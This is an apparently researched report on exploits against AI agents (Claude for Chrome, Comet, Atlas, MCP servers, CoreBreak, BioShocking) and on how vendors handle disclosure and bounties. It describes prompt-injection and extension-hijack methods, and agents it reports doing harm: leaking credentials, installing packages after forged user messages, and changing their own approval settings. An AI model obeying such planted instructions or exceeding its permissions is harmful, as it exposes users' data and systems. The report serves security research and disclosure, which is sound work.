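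The safer agents also had weaknesses. Copilot ignored frames, but it was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different sites. Microsoft helped fund the research through gifts, but the paper still reports this result. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page or frame, because it is an extension with access to every site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner single it out for particular caution on the study's website. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the website, updated in April, advises only caution.

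Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, that agentic browsers frequently violate the policy. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports working exploits that stole data and confused one session with another, and urges developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. It doesn't name the products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Atlas is no longer available, but the same question about isolation applies to OpenAI's Chrome extension.

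### Extensions that command the agent

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to the browser, such as ad blocking. Many extensions have permission to run code on the pages a user visits. If an agent receives its instructions through one of those pages, a malicious extension may be able to send it instructions too.

The browser security company LayerX found a flaw of this kind in Claude for Chrome and named it ClaudeBleed, according to CyberScoop. The agent accepted messages from any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, without checking who had put the script there. Even an extension with no special permissions could therefore instruct Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic limited these outside requests to nine fixed tasks, so an extension could no longer write its own instructions.

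Manifold Security found that another extension could still start those tasks, because Claude for Chrome treated a script's click as the user's own (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, most recent Google document or calendar. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in that mode, and 9.6 if the user had switched on "Act without asking", which removes the approval step.

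Manifold got the same result with three of Anthropic's models, Opus, Sonnet and Fable. A better model would not have helped, because the prompt was one of Anthropic's own and appeared to come from the user, so the model had no reason to refuse. Manifold showed that a forged click could start a task, but to steal anything, an attacker would also need a way to collect what Claude had read.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July, eight releases later, and found the same code. There was still no patch on 14 July. Malwarebytes explains in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) that the earlier repair changed the requests an extension could make without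 changing which extensions could make them.

*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that malicious extensions could manipulate Claude's agent and those in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

In November, researchers showed that an extension could also reach beyond the browser. Claude Desktop is an agent that can run commands on the user's computer, and its Dispatch feature lets people send it tasks from a phone. Forever Security, a device-security company, found that Dispatch also accepted instructions through an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. In the test described in The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), a script on the site sent Claude four prompts asking it to install a software package. Claude held off at first because the package was unfamiliar, but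 proceeded after a follow-up message written as if by the user. The extension controlled the page where Claude's approval requests appeared, so the script could grant them. The package then opened the computer's calculator, a harmless demonstration that an attacker could run code.

The model's caution was a factor here, but the model had little evidence of whether the request was legitimate. Its assessment relied on the conversation with the user, and the attacker was writing the user's side of that conversation.

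According to the researchers, Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. They say the company told them in October that it would retire Dispatch and was aiming for the end of that month. They also say the flaw was still exploitable in early November, when Anthropic wrote on its help page that existing users could keep the feature "for now". Forever Security says that two other Claude features allow the same attack, but it has not yet published a test of either.

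All these attacks need a hostile extension in the victim's browser. Getting one installed is a real obstacle, though an attacker can also compromise an update to an extension the user already trusts. Without an agent, a hostile extension can normally do damage only within its own permissions. An extension with access to claude.ai alone could not read the user's Gmail or install software. But it can use the agent's wider access by giving Claude instructions, which makes this another case of the confused deputy.

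### Flaws in MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools for tasks such as searching a database or editing files. The model chooses a tool and supplies the inputs, which the server passes to other software. If the server doesn't check those inputs, anyone who can influence them may be able to make the other software do something the tool was not meant to do.

The program that connects to a server can be vulnerable too. In July 2025 the software company JFrog published CVE-2025-6514, a critical flaw in mcp-remote, which connects agents on a user's machine to MCP servers elsewhere. An attacker who controlled a server could run commands on the machine that connected to it. The flaw was in how mcp-remote handled the connection, so the attacker did not have to fool a model.

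He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, cite JFrog's report and set out to collect such flaws systematically. They searched the CVE catalogue for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP and found 119, or 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries. They excluded 72 that concerned some other MCP, since the same initials also occur in chip packaging, Linux drivers and healthcare. They also excluded eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

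The list of 24 is missing some serious flaws. According to the paper, its filtering kept every high-severity case known from public advisories, but the list includes neither CVE-2025-6514 nor CVE-2025-49596, a critical flaw in the official MCP Inspector tool that the paper mentions. The researchers have kept adding records since the February snapshot and describe the 24 as a starting point for research.

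The flaws in that sample have familiar causes. The paper attributes 18 of the 24 to insufficient input validation, meaning the software acted on what it received without checking it properly. Four involve inadequate access control, such as a shared password written into the code, and three come from gaps in the protocol; a flaw can have more than one cause. Eleven of the flaws were in servers, eight in the client programs that connect to them and five in software development kits (SDKs), the toolkits developers use to build both. The researchers rate 21 of the flaws as high or critical, but warn against reading much into so few published cases.

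Anthropic's server for Git, the program developers use to track code changes, shows how an injection and a software flaw can combine. The server passed the model's arguments to Git without checking them. An attacker who influenced those arguments, for instance through text the agent had read, could run commands on the developer's machine. A separate flaw let requests reach outside the one project folder the server was supposed to be limited to. Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.12.17. Without them, a hijacked agent could still have misused Git, but only within the limits the server's designers intended.

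A flaw in an SDK can affect many products at once. The TypeScript SDK for MCP originally left a known protection against DNS rebinding switched off. This technique makes an outside web address point to the visitor's own computer, so a malicious web page could use it to reach an MCP server running there. The SDK's maintainers turned the protection on in version 1.24.0, but each product built with the SDK stayed exposed until its own developers updated.

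None of the six cases that He and colleagues examine closely needed a new technique. They blame the MCP specification more than individual developers, because it left authentication and input checks largely to each implementation. Stricter rules would probably help, but the researchers label only three of the 24 flaws as protocol flaws. Passing unchecked input to a system command was a well-known mistake long before MCP, and a better specification would still depend on developers to follow it.

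### CoreBreak: tool calls without a model

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, showed that some harnesses would run a tool when no model had requested it. They call the flaws CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), the software recognised a tool request by its form and did not check where it had come from. An attacker who could supply data in that form could bypass the model and every safeguard in its training and instructions.

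The flaws affected software that developers use to build and run agents, and some were easier to exploit than others. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), an attacker had to be an authenticated user of the agent service, and could then send a forged tool request that the service might carry out directly. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the attacker could use only the tools that the customer had given that agent. The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity. AWS fixed it on its own servers at the end of July, so customers had nothing to install.

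Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit for Python, which lets a developer require human approval before an agent uses a sensitive tool. An attacker who could alter the record of the agent's session could forge that approval. The flaw scored 9.3. Google's fix, released on 16 July, checks each approval against the request in the record, including the tool's name and the details supplied. The same release closed a second route to the tools in a newer, optional mode.

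Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, had flaws in the software that connects two coding agents to outside tools. To exploit them, an attacker first needed code running inside the agent's sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain the agent. A malicious software package could supply that code, which could then use tools outside the sandbox, including ones that look up secrets or deploy software. The flaws scored 6.3. Vercel fixed them by giving each genuine request from the model a short-lived authorisation that works only once.

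AWS kept a similar shortcut in Strands, its open-source toolkit for building agents. If the latest message in a conversation contains a tool request, Strands runs the tool without first calling the model. Someone proposed removing the shortcut in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it, and The Hacker News found the code still there on 5 August. AWS told the researchers that customers were responsible for this part of their applications, and added a documentation page warning developers not to let outsiders write into the message history. Applications that follow this advice are safe from the attack, but developers have to know to check whether theirs accept structured messages from outsiders, which may leave them vulnerable.

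Ingber and Ivgi gave their proof-of-concept code to the vendors and did not publish it. The public advisories contain no information on whether anyone had used the flaws in a real attack. In June, Vercel had fixed a related weakness that also involved forged approvals, and it credited Anthropic's security team and Claude for their help. Ingber and Ivgi attribute that discovery to Mythos, an Anthropic model, so an AI system may have found part of the same problem before they presented their findings.

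### Why some repairs last

A harness flaw is usually easier to fix than a model's susceptibility to persuasion because a programmer can state exactly what must not happen. Google's toolkit can reject an approval that doesn't match the original request, however the attacker presents it. Perplexity's second patch for PleaseFix was the same kind of rule. No comparable rule exists for persuasion because an attacker can reword a request in more ways than anyone can list in advance.

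A code fix lasts only if its rule is right, though, and vendors often need several attempts. Another AWS flaw was in an AgentCore SDK helper that installs software packages for an agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) says the helper used an incomplete list of forbidden characters, so a specially written package name could run commands in the agent's sandbox. AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule. The security company BeyondTrust got around that too, and AWS had to fix the helper again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*. AWS now also advises developers not to give the helper model-generated package names.

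Meged had a similar experience with Claude Code Action, the software that runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on GitHub. He reported one flaw after another, and Anthropic fixed each and paid him for it. But each fix showed him where the company now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look next. In the final round he recovered secrets by a route that none of the earlier fixes had closed. He told Help Net Security that the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy, but he complained that paying for each bypass separately encouraged Anthropic to treat a design weakness as a series of isolated bugs. Harness flaws can therefore keep returning, much as injections do, when an agent's safety depends on dozens of separate decisions about what to trust.

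A vendor can also reduce the damage by taking away access that the agent doesn't need. Zenity found that a single prompt could make an agent on AWS's AgentCore service reveal its temporary credentials. Because the default permissions were too broad, those credentials also gave access to other agents' source code and stored conversations in the same account and region. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that AWS closed the route to the credentials by February 2026, about two months after Zenity's report. The excessive permissions remained until at least September.

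Vendors can remove authority that an agent doesn't need. Perplexity's patch removed Comet's access to local files, and AWS eventually dealt with its excessive permissions. In both cases the agent could do its job without the access it lost. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues that vendors fix implementation bugs while "no patch touches" the authority an agent carries. That is too strong as a general claim, but it holds for authority the agent needs. An agent that manages someone's email has to read the inbox and send messages, so its vendor cannot remove that authority without defeating the product's purpose.

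## How are flaws in agents reported and made public?

Researchers report most agent flaws through coordinated disclosure. A researcher tells the vendor privately, and the vendor's staff triage the report by checking that the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding whether to act. If they accept the report, the vendor fixes the flaw and often pays the researcher a reward, called a bug bounty. The vendor may then publish a security advisory or obtain a CVE. The researcher publishes the details once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

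Flaws in agents can be reported and made public much as flaws in other software are. Pillar Security found that an attacker could run code through Antigravity, Google's coding tool, even in the mode meant for security-conscious users. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. The flaw was in the harness, so Google could fix it in code. The process works less well when the flaw lies in how the model responds to the text it reads.

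### How model behaviour complicates each step

Triage depends on reproducing the flaw. A conventional bug breaks the software's specification and usually recurs when someone repeats the same steps. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that an AI feature's specification amounts to little more than responding helpfully. Staff may therefore be unable to say whether a bad response is a bug, and the response may not recur on a second attempt. Microsoft asks people who report attacks on its Copilot assistant for the conversation ID, which should let staff examine the original exchange even if they can't repeat it. OpenAI (2026) requires a reported injection to work at least 50 per cent of the time.

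OpenAI's threshold gives researchers a clear test but leaves out attacks that would still be worth a criminal's time. An injection that works one time in ten would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read it.

Fixes are also harder to verify. When a vendor retrains a model or adds a classifier on its own servers, every customer gets the change at once, and no version number records it. An outsider who finds that an attack has stopped working can't easily tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw or the model just happened to refuse that time. Administrators also use the version numbers in a CVE to see which installations they need to update, but a flaw fixed in the cloud can still have a CVE. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and AWS fixed CoreBreak on their own servers, and both flaws have CVEs.

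A CVE normally describes a flaw in one product, but a weakness in a model affects everything built on it. Rehberger notes in Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Google's Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters, and that every application using the models inherits this weakness. Responsibility can also be split between companies. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even though Microsoft builds products on those models. Maugeri (2025) writes in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* that it is unclear whether the CVE system is ready for such flaws.

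Vendors and researchers also disagree about whether susceptibility to injection is a vulnerability. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", a product feature that can do unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google says such features often shouldn't be disabled but need protection against large-scale exploitation. An agent's ability to read strangers' web pages fits the description of an abuse risk fairly well.

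*Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, reports that vendors classed several of its successful attacks as intended behaviour and declined to fix them. The researchers attribute this largely to the user setting the attack in motion, for example by having the agent search the web or copy a software project. They object that these are ordinary uses of a coding agent and that the consequences are severe. The objection is strong, because a user who asks for a web search has not agreed to run a stranger's code.

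Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, by contrast, calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. The label affects who has to act, because a vendor is expected to fix what it accepts as a vulnerability and tell its users, but can respond to a known risk by asking users to be careful. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes users responsible for checking proposed commands before approving them. That is reasonable when the agent asks for approval, but it doesn't protect against attacks that never trigger a request.

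### What four vendors accept and pay for

*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), a conference poster whose title is a phrase from Google's rules, examines how vendors handle reports of AI vulnerabilities. It starts from a list of 264 vendors and sorts their disclosure policies by approach. Some vendors explicitly welcome these reports. Others exclude them, offer no way to submit them, or never mention AI, which leaves researchers unsure whether to report.

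OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have written rules that mention AI. None of them normally pays for jailbreaks through the programmes compared here, but all will consider reports of prompt injections that let an attacker harm someone else.

| Vendor | Injection reports it accepts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and causes harm or leaks data | Must work at least half the time |
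| Anthropic | Data theft through injection, after an initial refusal | Excludes "model content and responses"; pays $100 if the outcome is a documentation change |
| Google | Injection causes a harmful action or leaks data | Excludes injection as such, and issues Google already knows about |
| Microsoft | Injection takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges | Usually pays nothing if only the attacker is affected, or if a broad mitigation is under way |

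OpenAI introduced its rule on 25 March 2026 with a new Safety Bug Bounty, which runs alongside its older bounty for security flaws. The new programme accepts reports of serious risks even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities, and staff can move a report from one programme to the other. Researchers therefore don't have to prove that an attack is a security vulnerability before OpenAI will review it.

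Microsoft grades a prompt injection by its result and by what the victim has to do. Stealing another user's data is Critical if the attack is zero-click and Important if the victim must click something. Its Copilot bounty covers only attacks with those two grades that work on the latest version. By these criteria, EchoLeak would be Critical, and Rehberger's earlier attack on Copilot, which needed a click, would be Important.

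Google's AI bounty programme, launched in October 2025, pays for the consequences of manipulating a model but not for merely making it say something. Two news reports that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections are out of scope, while OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. According to Particle News, the top award is $20,000 for a "rogue action" in a flagship product, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty, and attacks that steal data earn up to $15,000.

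Google has also extended its rewards to Chrome's agent and pays up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the agent's security boundaries, according to daily.dev. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes for the Chrome security team that indirect prompt injection is the main new threat to every agentic browser.

Google does not pay for reports of issues it already knows about, a condition in its first criteria for AI bugs (Google, 2023). For Antigravity, Willison notes, Google listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as known issues, so researchers could no longer earn anything by reporting them. According to a page quoted in a discussion on Brian Lovin's website, the agent is cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". Such a list is a useful warning to users, but it also removes a financial reason to investigate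 how serious the known issues are.

Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 is the least clear about injection, which it doesn't mention by name. The policy covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code but excludes issues with what the model says. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat the model's restrictions whatever the request. An injection that steals data may seem to belong to neither programme. Rehberger, also known as Wunderwuzzi, faced this ambiguity when he showed that Claude could be induced to upload a user's private data to an attacker's account. Anthropic first called it a model safety issue and later acknowledged that such reports are in scope, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

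Other parts of Anthropic's policy limit what researchers can earn. Vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause count as one. The company is working on a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompts and warns that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible. It has also closed several injection reports as "informative", reportedly including one about Claude Code's auto mode.

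Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's policy specifies when a flaw will get a CVE, and Microsoft's severity table doesn't link its ratings to CVEs. A company can accept a report, rate the flaw critical and pay the researcher without telling the public that the flaw existed.

### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, a security researcher working with a team from Johns Hopkins University, found that a stranger could hijack three agents that work on GitHub by writing text there: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. An attacker could make each agent reveal secrets such as access keys. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control".

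Guan reported the Anthropic flaw on 17 October 2025, the Google flaw on 29 October and the Copilot flaw on 8 February 2026, according to a timeline in BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him $100, the amount its current policy sets for reports that lead to documentation changes. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then reopened it and paid $500 in March.

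Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft published no advisories and assigned no CVEs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic did add to the security advice in its documentation. Guan told The Register, in an interview reposted by ThreatCluster, that some users had their systems set to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger. The automated scanners that companies use to look for known flaws would also miss these if they rely on CVEs.

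The Next Web blames vendors' silence on the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents, since injection stems partly from model behaviour and the available fixes are incomplete. That is only part of the explanation, because the vendors could have warned users to upgrade without claiming to have solved prompt injection. These tools had versions that users could update, and Anthropic had already fixed a data-leaking flaw in Claude Code that has a CVE.

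### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Rehberger tried to make such silence harder to maintain by running the Month of AI Bugs, a campaign to publish flaws in AI agents every weekday. He had the idea about two years earlier, when ChatGPT gained plugins, and prepared the campaign over many evenings and weekends.

Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) announced a series of more than 20 posts to help developers, testers and users recognise common mistakes in agents, mainly coding agents, and discuss remedies before deploying them. The series was also meant to counter marketing for systems that nobody yet knew how to build securely. The announcement named 12 products: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex, Claude Code, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer, GitHub Copilot's agent mode, Amp, Manus, OpenHands, Devin, Windsurf and Cursor.

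Rehberger wrote in his paper the following February that the campaign had documented more than two dozen flaws. Some allowed zero-click data theft, and others let an attacker run code on the developer's machine or plant instructions in the agent's memory. He found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed. One experienced researcher working mostly in his spare time was therefore enough to find flaws across most of a new industry, though the total gives little indication of how many flaws each product had.

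He reported the flaws privately before publishing. Many vendors fixed theirs quickly, some within days, but others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped replying. The announcement doesn't list which vendors were in each group. In the cases already described, Anthropic had fixed its Claude Code flaw and Microsoft had fixed the Copilot settings flaw by mid-August, but OpenHands was still vulnerable that month and Google's models still followed instructions in invisible text in December.

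Rehberger privately reported security flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's code, and in November it released Antigravity, which was based on that code. Rehberger tested Antigravity within about a week and described five security problems, including ways of stealing data that he had already reported to Windsurf. His earlier report had evidently not protected users of the new product. Google began listing known issues publicly only after researchers had started to report them. Rehberger guessed that the product's release had surprised Google's security team.

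The campaign's website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), describes publicity about unresponsive vendors as a way to encourage accountability and calls on the industry to assess and fix flaws faster. In a later paper, Rehberger argues more broadly that vendors increasingly treat insecure designs as normal and pass the responsibility to users. He compares this to the normalisation of deviance, in which organisations come to accept a dangerous practice because nothing terrible has happened yet.

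### What researchers gain from publishing

Rehberger published as an individual, but companies that sell security products disclosed many of the best-known agent flaws. These companies tend to give attacks names, such as PleaseFix or ClaudeBleed. A name gives people a way to refer to a flaw that has no CVE. It also attracts press coverage, which advertises the company for free.

Magid and Kupchik describe attacks on Antigravity in *The Space Race*, written for Lumia Security. They say there is no sure way to detect the attacks, then recommend the kind of monitoring that Lumia sells and invite readers to get in touch. A company that sells protection benefits when a flaw sounds serious and the vendor's own fix sounds inadequate. The findings may still be correct, and vendors have confirmed many flaws reported by such companies.

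Security firms also criticise each other over how they count flaws. Wallarm, which sells security for the interfaces between programs, reported more than 400 AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024. Fluency Security says Wallarm counted almost any flaw near such an interface, whether or not it involved a model, and that the total reflected Wallarm's marketing priorities. Fluency Security is also a security company, but readers can easily check its accusation against the published definitions.

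Conferences favor novel attacks and good demonstrations, and their dates can determine when the public learns of a flaw. Zenity presented its Atlas findings at Black Hat seven months after reporting them to OpenAI. Speakers also reuse material, so the same flaws can return to the news. Rehberger presented his research at six events between August and December 2025.

University researchers have less commercial interest in their findings and can publish without a vendor agreeing that they have found a vulnerability. Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their study of browser agents after OpenAI declined their report. An academic paper needs a result that applies beyond one product, so it may explain a weakness well without leading to an entry in any vendor's records. *Takedown* reported 15 issues, two of which received CVEs.

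Bounties pay for each new, provable flaw, and encourage people to submit many reports. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, said that validated reports of AI flaws rose by 210 per cent and injection findings by 540 per cent in 2025, according to tianpan.co. The number of programmes that accept such reports rose by 270 per cent, so researchers had more places to send them. Some submissions are worthless, and Anthropic reserves the right to close false reports written by AI.

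Flaws in open-source projects are more visible than flaws in cloud services. Anyone can see changes to open-source code, and users have to install new versions themselves, so maintainers have good reason to publish advisories, as OpenClaw does. A cloud vendor can fix the same flaw on its servers without telling anyone, and its product may then look safer than OpenClaw simply because the vendor published less.

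### How long researchers should wait

For more than a decade, researchers have commonly given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, helped establish that period and now considers it too long. According to Hackaday, the team used to wait 30 more days after a patch so that users could install it. It is ending that extra wait and will publish 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

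Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other organisations' software, is making a similar change. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will wait 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. Both organisations say they are making the change because AI has made flaws easier to find. Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about a flaw, and Anthropic argues that different models will increasingly find the same bugs.

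There is some evidence that different people often find the same flaw in an agent independently. Three people separately reported the flaw in GitHub Copilot's settings, and two of the issues in *Takedown* were duplicates. These were human researchers looking at popular products, so the cases don't show how fast criminals find the same flaws.

Details of a flaw can also leak during an embargo, when everyone who knows about the flaw has agreed to keep quiet until a set date. In October 2026, details of PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, came out early and forced PHP's developers to rush out a release. On 17 November, Calif, the research firm involved in both cases, announced that a flaw in Java had leaked too, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project issued fixes that afternoon. Neither case involved an agent, but a flaw shared by several agent vendors would require an embargo among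 competitors, and many more people could break it.

The argument for waiting to publish is that good repairs take time. Hackaday cites a Reuters report in which experts and US officials link rushed patches to a recent series of outages at airlines, banks and other workplaces. Perplexity needed two patches and 114 days to fix PleaseFix. If Zenity had applied a 30-day limit, it would have published a working attack about 12 weeks before Perplexity had an effective fix.

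Vendors can also use the lack of a deadline to delay. Anthropic's bounty policy asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have written confirmation from the company. It supports their right to publish eventually and refers them to HackerOne's guidelines, but sets no time limit of its own. Under the limits Anthropic will apply to others, the Dispatch flaw that Forever Security says Anthropic accepted in May 2026 would have become public by mid-July instead of in November.

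Many researchers compromise by explaining an attack without releasing the text or code needed to repeat it. Rehberger left the exact text of his attacks out of his Antigravity post, and the researchers who found CoreBreak gave their code only to the vendors. Withholding these details probably delays attackers less for an injection than for a conventional exploit. Calif's Java attack required skilled work on the layout of a program's memory, whereas someone who understands the idea behind an injection can write a new one in ordinary language.

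Setting a disclosure deadline also assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw in time. This is reasonable for most harness flaws, but for a weakness in the model, the vendor may only be able to block one attack route or add a filter. If it does neither, waiting longer doesn't help users. After Rehberger published the problem with invisible characters, developers could at least scan their own files for them without waiting for Google to change its models.

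## How fast are disclosures accumulating?

No complete public register of exploits against AI agents appears to exist. The CVE catalogue omits many of the flaws described above. Vendors, academics and security companies keep their own lists, each with different criteria for inclusion, so a count means little unless the list's scope and criteria are given with it.

### The main public disclosures since October 2024

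The table below lists a selection of disclosures, most of them already discussed and a few new. *Open Sesame!*, from aicentral, describes two early flaws in Perplexity's Comet, and Root.cz's *ShadowPrompt* covers one that let any website send instructions to Claude for Chrome. The July flaws in coding tools and in ChatGPT's Agent Builder come from *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a monthly reading list from the security company Adversa AI. Dates are publication dates unless marked as the date of the private report to the vendor. A dash marks a missing detail.

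| Date | Finder | Product | Kind of flaw | Fix status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Rehberger | Claude computer use | Web page got the agent to run a program | Closed as "informative" |
| Jun 2025 | Aim Security | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Zero-click data theft by email | Fixed |
| Aug 2025 | Rehberger, Vervier, Marzuk | GitHub Copilot | Agent could change its own approval setting | Fixed |
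| Aug 2025 | Rehberger | 12 named products (Month of AI Bugs) | Data theft and code execution through injection | Some fixed, some reports unanswered |
| Oct 2025 | LayerX | Comet (CometJacking) | Instructions in a link led to data theft | Perplexity at first saw no security impact |
| Nov 2025 | — | Comet | Local MCP interface gave system-level access | Disabled after publication |
| Nov 2025 | Rehberger | Google Antigravity | Five flaws, including data theft | Google listed known issues |
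| Dec 2025 (reported) | Koi Security | Claude for Chrome (ShadowPrompt) | Any website could instruct the agent | — |
| Jan 2026 | — | Anthropic's Git MCP server | Unchecked inputs could run commands | Fixed |
| Jan 2026 (reported) | Pillar Security | Google Antigravity | Code execution despite the secure mode | Fixed |
| Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 (reported) | Guan and Johns Hopkins | Three agents on GitHub (Comment and Control) | Strangers' text made agents reveal secrets | Bounties paid, no CVEs |
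| Mar 2026 | Zenity | Comet (PleaseFix) | Calendar invitation exposed local files | Fixed at the second attempt |
| By Apr 2026 | Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Seven browser agents | Weak separation between websites | Responses varied |
| May 2026 | LayerX | Claude for Chrome (ClaudeBleed) | Other extensions could instruct the agent | Partly fixed |
| Jun 2026 | LayerX | Six browser agents (BioShocking) | Page posing as a game obtained credentials | Fixed in one product, says LayerX |
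| Jul 2026 | Manifold Security | Claude for Chrome | Forged click started a task | No patch by 14 July |
| Jul 2026 | MemGhost's developers | OpenClaw and a Claude-based agent | Email planted a false memory | — |
| Jul 2026 | — | A language model | Poisoning of the model | — |
| Jul 2026 | — | Connectors to outside services | Measurement, not an exploit | Not applicable |
| Jul 2026 | Intezer | AWS Kiro | Hidden text on a page led to code execution | Fixed |
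| Jul 2026 | — | Cursor (DuneSlide) | Two zero-click routes to code execution | — |
| Jul 2026 | Adversa AI | Cursor (DeepJack) | One click led to code execution | Still worked in version 3.9.8 |
| Jul 2026 | — | ChatGPT Agent Builder | Link created an agent with the victim's access | — |
| Aug 2026 | Zenity | Browser agents from five vendors (PleaseFix) | More than 20 flaws | Some fixed, others called intended behaviour |
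| Aug 2026 | Ingber and Ivgi | AWS, Google and Vercel software (CoreBreak) | Tools ran without the model's request | Fixed, except a shortcut in AWS's Strands |
| Sep 2026 | — | Five browser products (BragJack) | One extension could hijack the agents | — |
| Sep 2026 | Outside researcher | Meta Muse | Files and emails exposed if the user clicked "allow" | Clearer warning |
| Nov 2026 | Outside researcher | Meta Muse | Page imitated the browsing tool's messages | Meta says classifiers detect it |
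| Nov 2026 | Forever Security | Claude Desktop (Dispatch) | Extension could have software installed | Open in early November |
| Nov 2026 | NebuSec | Meta Muse | Web page led to control of the user's cloud computer | Fixed, says NebuSec |

Only four of the 30 lines date from the first twelve months. Disclosures probably became more frequent after autumn 2025, because browser agents were new products that year, but the lines are a selection and can't be used to calculate a rate. No line is dated December 2026, though disclosures may still have been published that month. The lines also cover different numbers of flaws. Rehberger's August campaign and Zenity's August talk together account for more than 40.

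The label "partly fixed" can also leave out important details. Anthropic released its first ClaudeBleed patch on 6 May 2026, and aicentral reports that LayerX got around it within three hours. When Manifold reported two more problems in the same extension later that month, Anthropic closed one as part of ClaudeBleed and decided that the other posed no separate threat, according to Хакер's *Claude для Chrome позволяет другим расширениям читать данные Gmail, Google Docs* (2026). Manifold's reports therefore added two flaws to its own list and none to Anthropic's.

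### BioShocking

LayerX's BioShocking attack, reported on 24 June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), raises the same problem across vendors. The researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded deliberately wrong answers. Once an agent was acting as if the usual rules didn't apply in the game, the page sent it to the victim's GitHub repository, where the victim was signed in, and had it copy out login credentials as the next move. The name comes from the video game *BioShock*, in which someone manipulates a character into accepting a false reality.

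The attack worked on all six products LayerX tried: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, and the smaller Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. None of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its rules. The credentials were in a harmless text file made for the test, but LayerX says a real attacker could have directed the agent to any site where the user was signed in.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies didn't reply. BioShocking would be one entry in a register of techniques, six in a register of affected products, and perhaps two in a register that relied on vendors' acknowledgements.

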